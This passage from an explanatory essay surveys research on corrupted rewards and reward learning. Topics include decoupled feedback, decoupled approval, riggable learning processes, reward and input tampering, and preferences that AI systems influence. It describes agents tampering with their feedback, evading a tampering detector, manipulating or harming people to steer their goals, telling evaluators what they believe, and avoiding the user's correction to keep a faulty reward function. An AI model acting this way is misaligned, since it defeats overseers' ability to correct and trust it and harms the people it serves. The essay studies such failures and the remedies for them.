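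Random errors are much easier to handle than this sort of corruption. Suppose an automatic judge fails 20 per cent of completed tasks and passes 20 per cent of uncompleted ones. An agent that completes a task with probability x passes with probability 0.2 + 0.6x, so anyone who knows the error rates can work out x. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies this type of correction to agents that operate a computer. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) shows that if tests score every answer in a group and all the scores flip together with probability p, the average training signal shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2p. The signal still points in the right direction when p is below one half, though this does not hold for faulty verifiers in general. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), an adversary can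 replace rewards with any value, but only in randomly selected samples, which on average make up less than half of the total. The shower sensor, by contrast, is wrong every time, so repeating the measurement does not expose the error.

### Every world has a mirror image

A policy's *regret* is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy would. Everitt and colleagues prove that if nothing limits what the true rewards or the corruption could be, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

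Suppose the robot can either bake cakes or stand in the shower, and it observes a reward of 0.8 for baking and 1 for the shower. At least two possible worlds are consistent with these observations.

| | Baking | Standing in the shower |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward in both worlds | 0.8 | 1 |
| True reward in the original world | 0.8 | 0 |
| True reward in the mirror world | 0.2 | 1 |

In the original world, the shower sensor is faulty. In the mirror world, the shower reading is right and the kitchen reading is wrong. Over 100 steps, a robot that always bakes has no regret in the original world, but in the mirror world it earns 20 when it could have earned 100, a regret of 80. If it always stands in the shower, its regret is 80 in the original world and zero in the mirror world. If it spends half its time on each, its regret is 40 in either world, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case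 regret across the two worlds.

The general proof has the same structure.

1. Take any world and replace each true reward r with 1 − r. Change the corruption function so that every state still gives the same observed reward as before.
2. The agent now observes the same things in both worlds, so it behaves in the same way in both.
3. The two true rewards of any state add up to 1. A policy that earns G over t steps in the original world therefore earns t − G in the mirror world.
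4. Let M be the most and m the least that any policy can earn in the original world. The most that any policy can earn in the mirror world is then t − m.
5. The agent's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more.
6. M − m is also the greatest regret possible in the original world. Choosing the original world with the largest M − m gives the theorem.

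The mirror world resembles the reversed explanation of the chess player Vera, in which she wants to lose and chooses badly. Both reverse the goal together with the process that links it to the evidence. It is reasonable to assume that a kitchen sensor that turns good into bad is far less likely than a wet sensor that sticks at its maximum, but the theorem applies to agents that make no assumptions about corruption. Everitt and colleagues find the result unsurprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between the observed and the true reward.

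### Why caring about the true reward is not enough

Everitt and colleagues next made the problem much easier by assuming that at most q of the n risky states are corrupt. They also assumed that the agent can get from any state to any other and stay in any of them, and that good states are common (for example, that at least half the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more).

They compared an agent that maximises observed reward with a Bayesian agent that maximises expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence. If q is at least 2, there are sets of possible worlds, all meeting these conditions, in which both agents can have a long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per step. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, this is close to the maximum when n is large.

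Suppose a house has ten rooms whose observed rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two rooms are corrupt. The Bayesian agent visits them all, and its prior beliefs then make one room look best, say the one that shows 1. But the agent would see the same rewards if that room were really worth 0.1 and the room that shows 0.1 were worth 1. Only two rooms would be corrupt in that case, and the house would have as many good rooms as before. The agent would settle in a room worth 0.1 when it could have had 1, and lose 0.9 at every step.

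An agent that distrusts a perfect reading and chooses the room that shows 0.9 can also be wrong, because that room could be the one worth 0.1. Whichever room the agent prefers, it is the wrong choice in some permitted world.

The agent pursues the true reward but has run out of evidence about it. It learns about a room's reward only while standing in that room, so its only evidence about a corrupt room is the reading it gets there, and going back produces the same number. Under the careful distal model of Cohen's magic box, the camera reports the goal correctly unless something blocks it. An agent with this model has the same problem whenever it cannot tell whether the view is blocked.

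The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that a bad world exists but does not show that the agent is likely to be in it, and it does not cover a few priors that are so balanced between rooms that no room ever looks strictly best. If the designers know that short circuits produce readings of exactly 1, they can put this into the prior and the agent will avoid the shower, but the agent could not have learned this fact from its rewards.

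Such bad luck is also more common than it sounds for agents that seek high readings, because they seek out inflated readings too. In the shower and lagoon examples, the agent preferred the corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues ran a standard learner that maximises observed reward in a small grid, where one tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and other tiles were really worth 0.9. After a million steps, its observed reward averaged about 0.92 and its true reward 0.03 or less. Quantilisation, which chooses at random among many high-scoring states, did better.

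### Hearing about one state from another

The robot could step out of the shower and ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea. Everitt and colleagues call this *decoupled* feedback, in which an agent in state s receives a report about a state s′ that may differ from s. They assume that corruption depends on where the agent receives the report, not on what it is about. A wet sensor therefore garbles everything the robot hears in the shower, but doesn't affect reports about the shower that it receives elsewhere.

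The smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. A pair such as (0, 1) lists the rewards of states 1 and 2 in that order, with a question mark where the agent receives no report.

| Type of feedback | Reports received in state 1 | Reports received in state 2 | True rewards that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
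| Ordinary | (0, ?) | (?, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, the true rewards are (0, 1) if neither state is corrupt, (0, 0) if state 2 is corrupt, and (1, 1) if state 1 is corrupt. The agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both states to be corrupt. With decoupled feedback, both states give the same complete report. If that report were wrong, both states would have to be corrupt, so it must be right.

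The agent was lucky that the reports agreed. If state 2 had reported (1, 1), one of the two states would have been corrupt and the agent could not have told which. With reports from a third state, it could have decided by majority. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every true reward if it can get reports about each state from at least one safe state, where the designers guarantee that feedback is correct, or from more than 2q states. At most q of those reports can be wrong, so most of them are correct. Under either condition, the regret per step of the Bayesian agent that failed in the ten rooms falls towards zero.

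The proof guarantees that learning takes a finite time on average, but the bound can be enormous. With 10 states, 4 actions and an average of 5 steps between the two states furthest apart, the bound is about 21 billion steps.

Everitt and colleagues consider which ways of learning a goal could meet the condition. Ordinary reinforcement learning can meet it only if no feedback is corrupt. Learning values from stories could meet it, because a robot can hear about almost any situation from almost anywhere. Learning from occasional careful evaluations could too, because the robot can receive them in a laboratory. Assistance games are a borderline case, because a person's actions mostly show how they value the states they can reach from where they are.

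They illustrate this last point with two rooms. The robot can choose a room or let the person's action influence where it goes next. In the first room, the person's action has no effect, so the robot learns nothing from it about what they want. In the second, the robot always sees the person acting as if they wanted it to stay. They may want this, or they may prefer the first room while a faulty sensor misreads their actions. The robot's observations fit both explanations. If it treats faults as less likely than working sensors, it will stay in the second room forever, even if the person wants the opposite. Everitt and colleagues add that such traps are harder to construct for assistance games than for ordinary reinforcement learning, so agents in assistance games may be less vulnerable.

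### Who vouches for the safe state

Someone has to know in advance which states are safe or how many can be corrupt. The agent cannot learn this from the reports alone, because a house where every state is corrupt in the same way looks the same as one where no state is. The designers therefore have to check the laboratory's feedback against something else they trust, and make sure that the robot can tell when it is in the laboratory and cannot tamper with the feedback there. The model assumes that the agent identifies its state correctly and that the corruption never changes. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if these assumptions fail.

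A single trusted observation can be enough to tell whether feedback is wrong if the possible faults are limited. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) gave language models a game with two buttons, exactly one of which pays a point. After four rounds, the scorekeeper's reports may reverse. If they do, either the buttons have swapped or the scorekeeper has started reporting the opposite of every result, and further reports can never show which. Nik Khah then added a verified record of what one later round paid. This record shows which happened, but only because the rules state that a scorekeeper who starts lying never stops.

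The three larger models recognised a lying scorekeeper at least 93 per cent of the time, but they often called an honest one a liar. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, made this mistake in 38 per cent of cases where nothing had changed, even though it answered perfectly when the prompt stated what had happened. The models had even more trouble acting on their verdicts. In games where two of them had correctly called the scorekeeper a liar, they still went by its report more than 80 per cent of the time when asked in a separate prompt which of two new buttons gave a reward. Nik Khah used older models and required a single letter with no written reasoning, so newer models that reason first might do much better. The theorem shows only that the true reward can be learned from the right data, and a trained system may not use those data well.

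Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, assume that rewards are sometimes missing, for instance because the supervisor has gone home, but never false. A missing reward is less likely to mislead the agent than a corrupt one, because the agent knows that it is missing. The agent assumes that any reward it can never see has the lowest possible value. In one example, it can go up to some gold bars, right to a snake, or left to something it will never see, which is either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. It chooses the gold because it assumes the worst about what it can't see.

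*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* gives the agent an advisor instead. The advisor has to avoid catastrophic actions and take a nearly optimal one with some positive probability. The regret bound allows for corrupt states, in which both the reward signal and the advisor become unreliable. The designers then have to guarantee that the advisor meets both conditions in the uncorrupted states.

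### When every source makes the same mistake

A majority vote can correct faults that depend on where the robot is. But if the robot's owner believes that any dish that looks clean is clean, the robot will hear the same wrong answer about the dishes whether it asks in the kitchen, the hall or the garden. Every state is then corrupt, so q equals the number of states and the robot can never collect more than 2q reports. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational people and mistaken evaluations probably call for different assumptions.

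A capable agent can learn the consistent mistakes in its feedback. Friedl and colleagues consider an agent that answers questions and earns reward when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn their pattern, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions will say what the evaluator believes, even when the agent knows that belief is wrong. For example, an agent trained on an engineer's code reviews would learn to approve code containing the bugs that the engineer always misses.

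The risk remains even if all the feedback during training is correct. If the evaluator would make mistakes under some condition that never came up in training, the training data fit both an honest agent and one that imitates the evaluator. A training method that does not favor one over the other could produce either.

Consulting several evaluators helps only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation φ between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as k correlated ones:

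k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. A simulated panel with independent errors was right about 94 per cent of the time. Standard methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the two panels.

The theorem on decoupled feedback requires a limit, q, on how many sources can be wrong at once, but it does not require their errors to be independent. However, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. For those 51 items q is 9, and it would take ten correct judges to outvote the nine. Adding judges that share the error would also raise q.

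*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but counting votes did not reveal which one.

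### Asking about one action while taking another

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) turned decoupling into a practical training method. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks a supervisor to rate the other. Training then uses that rating to adjust the policy. The rating already takes long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to seek immediate approval.

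Suppose the supervisor rates baking 1 and pressing a button 0, but pressing the button adds 5 to the next rating. An agent that receives ratings of its own actions gets 1 for baking and 5 for pressing the button, so it learns to press the button. With decoupling, an agent that presses the button half the time adds an average of 2.5 to the ratings of both actions. Baking then averages 3.5 and pressing the button 2.5, so baking still rates 1 higher on average.

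Uesato and colleagues prove that tampering doesn't change the average adjustment if it adds the same amount to the rating of every action the agent might ask about. The REINFORCE rule multiplies the reward by ∇ log π, which averages to zero because the action probabilities sum to one. An added amount that doesn't depend on the action asked about therefore has no effect on average.

The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the feedback, so an agent could change its feedback by moving a block.

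| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with penalties from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent cannot affect | 6% | 14.8 |

(The two approval agents use the same learning algorithm, a policy-gradient method.)

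The detector had worked well on an agent trained without it, but the agent trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, which often escaped detection. Most of the improvement came from having the agent seek only immediate approval, since such an agent does not look for chances to tamper. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering, and the 6 per cent that was left matches the rate for the agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. The supervisor in these experiments was a network trained on the true rewards, so the results do not show how well the method works when the supervisor is mistaken.

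The source of the approval also matters in related methods. One is *MONA*, in which Farquhar and colleagues combine short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer's approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced a published comparison between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning. It then began testing overseers that learn what to approve, to measure how much protection MONA loses as their approval depends more on the agent's results.

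Uesato and colleagues think their assumption about tampering is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call *self-aggrandizing* actions, which specifically raise their own ratings. For example, a robot might persuade its owner that persuasive robots are the best kind. Asking the owner about persuasion separately would not help, because the owner would now sincerely approve of it. They suggest that the method might still work if the agent is unlikely enough to choose such an action at each step, but they have not proved this.

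## When an agent can steer what it learns to want

An agent that learns a goal while pursuing it can often gain by changing what it learns, because some goals are easier to achieve than others. An early forum post, *rigged reward learning*, describes a household robot with a switch that its owner sets to "tidy" or "cook". Cooking brings a higher expected reward, so the robot sets the switch to "cook" itself or manipulates the owner into doing so.

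Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out which ways of learning a goal let an agent steer what it learns to want. Developers usually learn a reward function first and then train an agent to maximise it. The paper considers agents that keep learning the reward function while they maximise it, so each action can affect the evidence about the goal as well as the outcome.

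### A child asks a parent

A child can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor, so the child asks one parent and adopts whichever goal that parent names. Becoming a banker is easy, and a child with that goal gets a reward of 10. Becoming a doctor is hard, and a child with that goal gets a reward of 1.

In the model, the agent has a *learning process* ρ that assigns each candidate reward function R a probability, P(R | h, ρ), after a complete history h. (Each R scores a whole history, so it is strictly a utility function.) Following Dewey's rule, the agent scores each possible future by the goal it would have in that future and chooses the policy with the highest expected score.

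Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that a learning process may have. It is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment fix the goal and the agent only discovers those facts. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives probabilities to the reward functions in each environment μ, such that for every history h

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

where ξ is the agent's prior belief about which environment it is in.

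A process is *unriggable* if the agent cannot shift the goal it expects to end up with. Let e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R be the average reward function after history h. The process is unriggable if, whatever has happened so far, the expected value of e(h) is the same for every policy π:

Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) × e(h) does not depend on π

Otherwise it is *riggable*. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, for the same reason that you cannot expect an honest test to raise your confidence in something. If you expected it to, you should already be more confident.

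The child always follows the same rule, but the rule can fall into any of the three classes, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Uninfluenceable |
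| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

If the parents agree, their shared opinion is a fact about the world, and the child can learn it by asking either of them. If the child knows that they disagree and what each will say, choosing which parent to ask is a way of choosing a career, so the child asks the mother and earns 10.

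In the middle case, suppose the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, but the child doesn't know this. A child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is the right goal, but still thinks the father is equally likely to agree or disagree. If facts about the world fix the goal, banking must be right whether or not the father agrees. But in the world where he disagrees, a child who asks him instead becomes certain that medicine is right. No fact about the world can make both goals right, so the process is influenceable, even though neither choice of parent makes banking more likely on average.

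A learning rule can sound careful and still let the agent rig the result. Armstrong's post *learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that is trying to learn whether people prefer cake or death. It can question two guards, one of whom always lies, and it will accept the truthful guard's answer once it is 99 per cent sure which guard that is. Suppose it is 98 per cent sure that the red guard is truthful and expects that guard to say "cake", but death is much easier to provide. The AI's best strategy is then to stop asking questions, so that it never reaches 99 per cent, or to take control of the red guard and force the answer "death".

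### Playing to lose

Unriggability concerns only the average goal, which leaves a loophole. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. If a coin lands heads, it plays white and earns 1 for a white win. If the coin lands tails, it plays black and earns 1 for a black win. Before the coin lands, the agent can press a switch that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides.

The agent has a 50 per cent chance of ending up with the reward for a white win whether or not it presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. But after pressing it, the agent earns its reward by losing. If it wins half its games when it tries to win and can lose 99 per cent of them on purpose, pressing the switch raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.99. The average over reward functions does not depend on which reward function is paired with which side.

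Requiring uninfluenceability may not close this loophole, because Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, and so the same optimal behaviour. The new process may need a larger set of possible environments.

The construction produces some strange goals. In the middle case of the parents, the right goal becomes 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D if both parents would say banker, and 0.5R_B + 0.5R_D if they would disagree, where R_B rewards banking and R_D rewards medicine. A child who hears "banker" from the mother gives these two worlds equal weight, so the goals average to R_B and the child behaves as before. But the first goal counts becoming a doctor as a loss, which no parent ever recommended.

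The theorem also applies to the chess player, so some uninfluenceable process would make it press the switch too. Under that process, the agent would have to believe that the coin might land differently depending on whether it pressed. The value of uninfluenceability therefore depends on which facts fix the goal and what the agent believes about them.

### Worse for every candidate

Riggable processes can lead to odder behaviour. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and that the child now loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever goal the child adopts.

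| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score if the goal is banking | 9 | 10 |
| Score if the goal is medicine | 0 | 1 |

Asking the mother leads to the banking goal and a score of 9, while asking the father leads to the medical goal and a score of 1. The child therefore asks the mother, even though asking the father scores 1 point higher under either goal.

Armstrong and colleagues say that an agent *sacrifices reward with certainty* when every possible outcome of its chosen policy scores lower than every possible outcome of some alternative, under every candidate reward function. They prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never does this if it acts optimally. An agent with a riggable process might not do it either, but there is always some relabelling that would make it do so. A relabelling replaces the candidates with other reward functions, preserving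 weighted averages, and leaves the learning process otherwise unchanged.

The proof builds the relabelling directly. If a process is riggable, then at some point two actions, a and b, lead on average to different reward functions. The proof relabels the candidates so that every other action scores 0 and these two score as follows.

| | Score for action a | Score for action b |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function that a leads to | 1 | 2 |
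| Reward function that b leads to | −1 | 0 |

The agent expects 1 from a and 0 from b, so it chooses a, although b scores 1 point more in both rows.

This theorem identifies a fault in the learning process but does not predict what any particular agent will do. The relabelled reward functions may be ones that no designer would use, and an agent with a riggable process might behave well if its candidate reward functions are sensible. The child who prefers 9 to 1 is not inconsistent either, since someone with a single fixed reward function that gave 9 for asking the mother and 1 for asking the father would make the same choice. The choice is a mistake only if banking and medicine are rival accounts of what would be good for the child, as they are here, because the child asked in order to learn which career would be better.

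### Pointless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents on this example in a grid of 12 squares. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point, and the mother is two squares east. Some money is just north of the start, worth 10 if the goal is banking, and a stethoscope is just south, worth 1 if the goal is medicine. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1.

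The standard agent gives the two goals equal weight until it visits a parent, then adopts the answer of the first parent it visits. The counterfactual agent takes the right goal to be whatever the mother would say if it visited her, so it doesn't need to visit her if it already knows what she would say. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct when calculating each agent's true reward.

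| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Reward by its own reckoning | True reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
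| The parents agree, but either answer is equally likely | Asks either parent's opinion from the nearer one, the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but walks to her anyway, because its learning process settles the goal only after the visit. The detour takes four extra moves. Going straight to the money would have been better under both goals, so the detour is another sacrifice with certainty.

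In the second case, the agent knows that either parent would say doctor, and that hearing this would leave it almost no reward to earn. By not asking, it keeps half its weight on banking and counts half of the reward of 10 for the money. In the third case, it asks the father because he is nearer. When the mother would have disagreed, it ends up with the wrong object and a reward of −0.3. The four equally likely outcomes are 9.7, 0.7, −0.3 and −0.3, which average 2.45.

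That third result counts as a failure only if we treat the mother as the authority. If the father's answer were equally valid, the standard agent would have saved two moves with no downside. The other two failures do not depend on which parent is right. The experiments are small enough to check by hand, so they illustrate the definitions but give little evidence of how often larger systems would fail in these ways.

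### The reward that would have been written

The counterfactual agent is an example of a general remedy. Suppose designers tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope. The agent can't affect a function that someone wrote an hour ago, but if someone is going to write it in an hour, the agent can write its own. Designers could instead tell the agent to maximise the reward function that would have been written in an hour if the agent had not been switched on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but the note is not evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

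This works for any learning process ρ. The designers choose a default policy π₀, such as doing nothing, and let the goal in each environment be whatever ρ would have concluded if the agent had followed π₀:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

The right-hand side depends on the environment and the default policy, but not on what the agent actually does, so the new process is uninfluenceable.

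Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that this approach requires the designers to define everything exactly before the agent starts. In the grid, asking the mother means entering her square, but in a real house somebody would have to specify what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. The designers also can't fix their mistakes later. If people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, the process is almost certainly riggable, because the agent's actions will affect which changes they make. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and revise.

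A reader of Armstrong's post also objected that an unriggable learning process can still leave the agent with an incentive to manipulate the people whose reactions its goal measures. Suppose the reward function measures how much the agent's human teacher smiles, and nothing the agent does can change that function. The learning process is then unriggable, but the agent still has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. The reader also worried about agents that wrongly assume, as part of their prior, that nobody can influence the goal. Such an agent might act in unexpected ways because its picture of its environment is false.

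### Two kinds of tampering

A designer also needs to know which part of a system the agent has a reason to interfere with. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, work this out with *causal influence diagrams*. These use squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises and circles for everything else, with arrows from causes to effects. (Armstrong shows in another post, *comparing reward learning reward tampering formalisms*, that this approach and his own are nearly equivalent.)

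In a diagram where each arrow means that one thing may affect another, an agent can have an incentive to influence something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path from a decision to a reward. If every path from it to a reward passes through the agent's later decisions, the agent can gain only by making it more informative. Because the arrows show only possible effects, a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists.

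In the main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user on the grid will correct the function if the agent passes by. The agent can also change it by stepping on two special tiles, which switch the value of a rock or a diamond between −1 and 1. A standard reinforcement learner sets both values to 1, which is called *reward function tampering*, and collects everything.

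In *input tampering*, the agent feeds false information to the reward function instead of changing the function itself. In a second version of the grid, the function counts the diamonds the agent can see in the goal area, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Holding a sheet of paper in front of Cohen's camera would be input tampering, while rewriting the program that reads the digits would be reward function tampering.

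One way to prevent reward function tampering is *current-reward optimisation*, in which the agent judges every possible future by the reward function it has now. Switching to a more generous function would therefore not raise its score. However, if the agent foresees that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks, it will avoid the user to keep its present function. To prevent this, the designers can make the agent plan as if its present function would always guide its actions. It then has no reason to avoid the user or step on the tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds. The drawback is that its behaviour can be inconsistent, since it may push rocks into the goal area and have to remove them after its function is corrected.

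Another approach, uninfluenceable learning, lets the agent plan for corrections in advance. A *direct learner*, such as the robot in an assistance game, tries to maximise the reward function the user intends and treats the user's input as evidence about it. In the grid, it goes to the user as soon as possible. A *counterfactual learner* predicts what correction the user would have made if the agent had followed a safe policy, and acts on that prediction.

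The remaining two principles deal with input tampering. A *history-based* reward function takes the whole record of actions and observations as input, so it can withhold reward from an agent that has just visited the tile with the fake diamonds. A *belief-based* reward function, which develops Hibbard's proposal, scores the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. Taping a picture to its lens therefore doesn't earn the agent more reward, because it still believes the real diamond is where it left it.

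| Design principle | Incentive it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Current-reward optimisation, anticipating later changes | Replacing the reward function with an easier one | The agent protects a faulty function from correction |
| Current-reward optimisation, ignoring later changes | Any influence on the reward function | The agent may undo its own earlier work |
| Direct learning | Falsifying the user's input | The agent may interrogate the user, or misread the input if its assumptions are wrong |
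| Counterfactual learning | Steering the user's corrections | The agent may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy |
| History-based reward | Tampering with inputs | Somebody has to write a function that recognises the finished task from the record |
| Belief-based reward | Tampering with inputs | The function may misinterpret the agent's beliefs |

These guarantees assume that the reward function is private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can inspect it, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The belief-based method also needs observations that sometimes reveal how the task is going. None of the principles helps if the reward function is a bad description of what people want.

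Everitt and colleagues also suggest a way to keep an uninfluenceable learning process open to revision. The agent learns from the process but plans as if nobody will change it. The agent then has no reason to prevent changes, so people can replace the process if it goes wrong. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) instead lets the agent refuse updates without penalty, then rewards each action as if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting.

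### Side effects without an incentive

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) shows that several of these remedies, along with decoupled approval, have the same structure. The designers choose a part of the world that the agent should not use as a means to its ends, such as a person's preferences or the reward function. They then reward the agent only for effects of its actions that do not pass through that part. To calculate the reward, they assume that this part develops as it would have under some default behaviour.

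In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person has already fallen in, it takes the short way. The agent plans around the person's position but has no preference about what that position is, so it is safe only if people seldom end up in the river by accident.

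Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *stable* if an agent with no reason to influence it is unlikely to harm it. In their simulation of a system that recommends articles, users become more interested in whatever they see. An agent with a path-specific objective changed users' preferences more slowly than an ordinary one, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But the preferences still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. The agent had no incentive to change its users, but predicting their tastes accurately meant repeatedly showing them the same topics.

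### When people really do change their minds

Some changes in what people want are harmless or even welcome. A tutor or a therapist, for example, is supposed to influence people. The counterfactual remedy relies on what a person would have wanted without the agent, but that may not be the right standard either.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of choosing which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at 100. If the AI maximises the total of Bob's ratings as he gives them, it will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead, since −100 + 100 + 100 is positive.

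The obvious alternative is for the AI to keep optimizing for the preferences Bob had at the start. That works if Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he believes in them when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him believing, and will convert him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*.

An AI can avoid some lock-in by serving the preferences a person would have had without it, but this doesn't prevent all undesirable influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet but never gets round to it, and he would hate it if he became one. Without the AI, he would go on wanting to be a poet, so an AI that serves those preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

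Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight objectives either encourages some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the AI often does nothing. They doubt there is a straightforward solution, but note that people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats the influence itself as the main problem and argues that developers should measure and govern how AI systems shape people's preferences over time.

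### Steering what other agents learn

An agent may also gain by changing what somebody else's agent learns. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) describes a game with two people, each helped by an AI that makes vaccines. The people want different proportions of two vaccines, and each AI learns what to make from what the people say. One of the AIs can change what the other learns to make by poisoning the other AI's owner, who then gives no feedback.

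Ward proposes that each AI assume all people want similar things. What the other owner says is then evidence about the AI's own goal, and the AI would lose that evidence by silencing them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this is a temporary solution at best. Once an AI has learned all it can about its goal, it has nothing more to learn from the other owner, and the incentive to manipulate returns. Ward agreed and suggested that keeping the AI uncertain for longer might help.

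People can steer a shared learner too. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) finds that when several people teach one machine, they can manipulate a common form of inverse reinforcement learning by acting strategically. They have less reason to mislead the machine if the actions it learns from have serious enough consequences for them. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), agents that could reward each other directly learned to cooperate, but the paper leaves open how to stop an agent from using this power to exploit the others.

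Manipulation also makes goals harder to infer. Ward proves that if a manipulator can make a person do anything, and its choice does not depend on what the person wants, then an observer can learn nothing about the person's goals from their behaviour. The same ambiguity arises even when no manipulation occurs, if the observer can't tell whether the person is being manipulated.

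## How to choose while the candidates disagree

Even an agent that doesn't tamper with its information channel may have to act before it knows its goal. Suppose the dishwasher is broken again and the kitchen robot can't reach its owner. It considers two candidates equally likely: the owner cares about clear counters, or the owner cares about clean dishes.

| Option | Score if the owner cares about clear counters | Score if the owner cares about clean dishes |
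|---|---|---|
| Hide the dishes in a cupboard | 1 | 0 |
| Wash them and leave them on the counter | 0 | 1 |
| Wash half and hide the rest | 0.6 | 0.6 |

### Four rules

A robot that follows the most likely candidate has to break a tie here. If the odds shift to 51 to 49 in favour of clear counters, it hides the dishes, and it scores 0 if the other candidate is true. The choice can also depend on how finely the designers divide the candidates. If they split "clean dishes" into an owner who cares most about glasses and one who cares most about plates, with a probability of 25 per cent each, clear counters becomes the most likely candidate even though the evidence hasn't changed.

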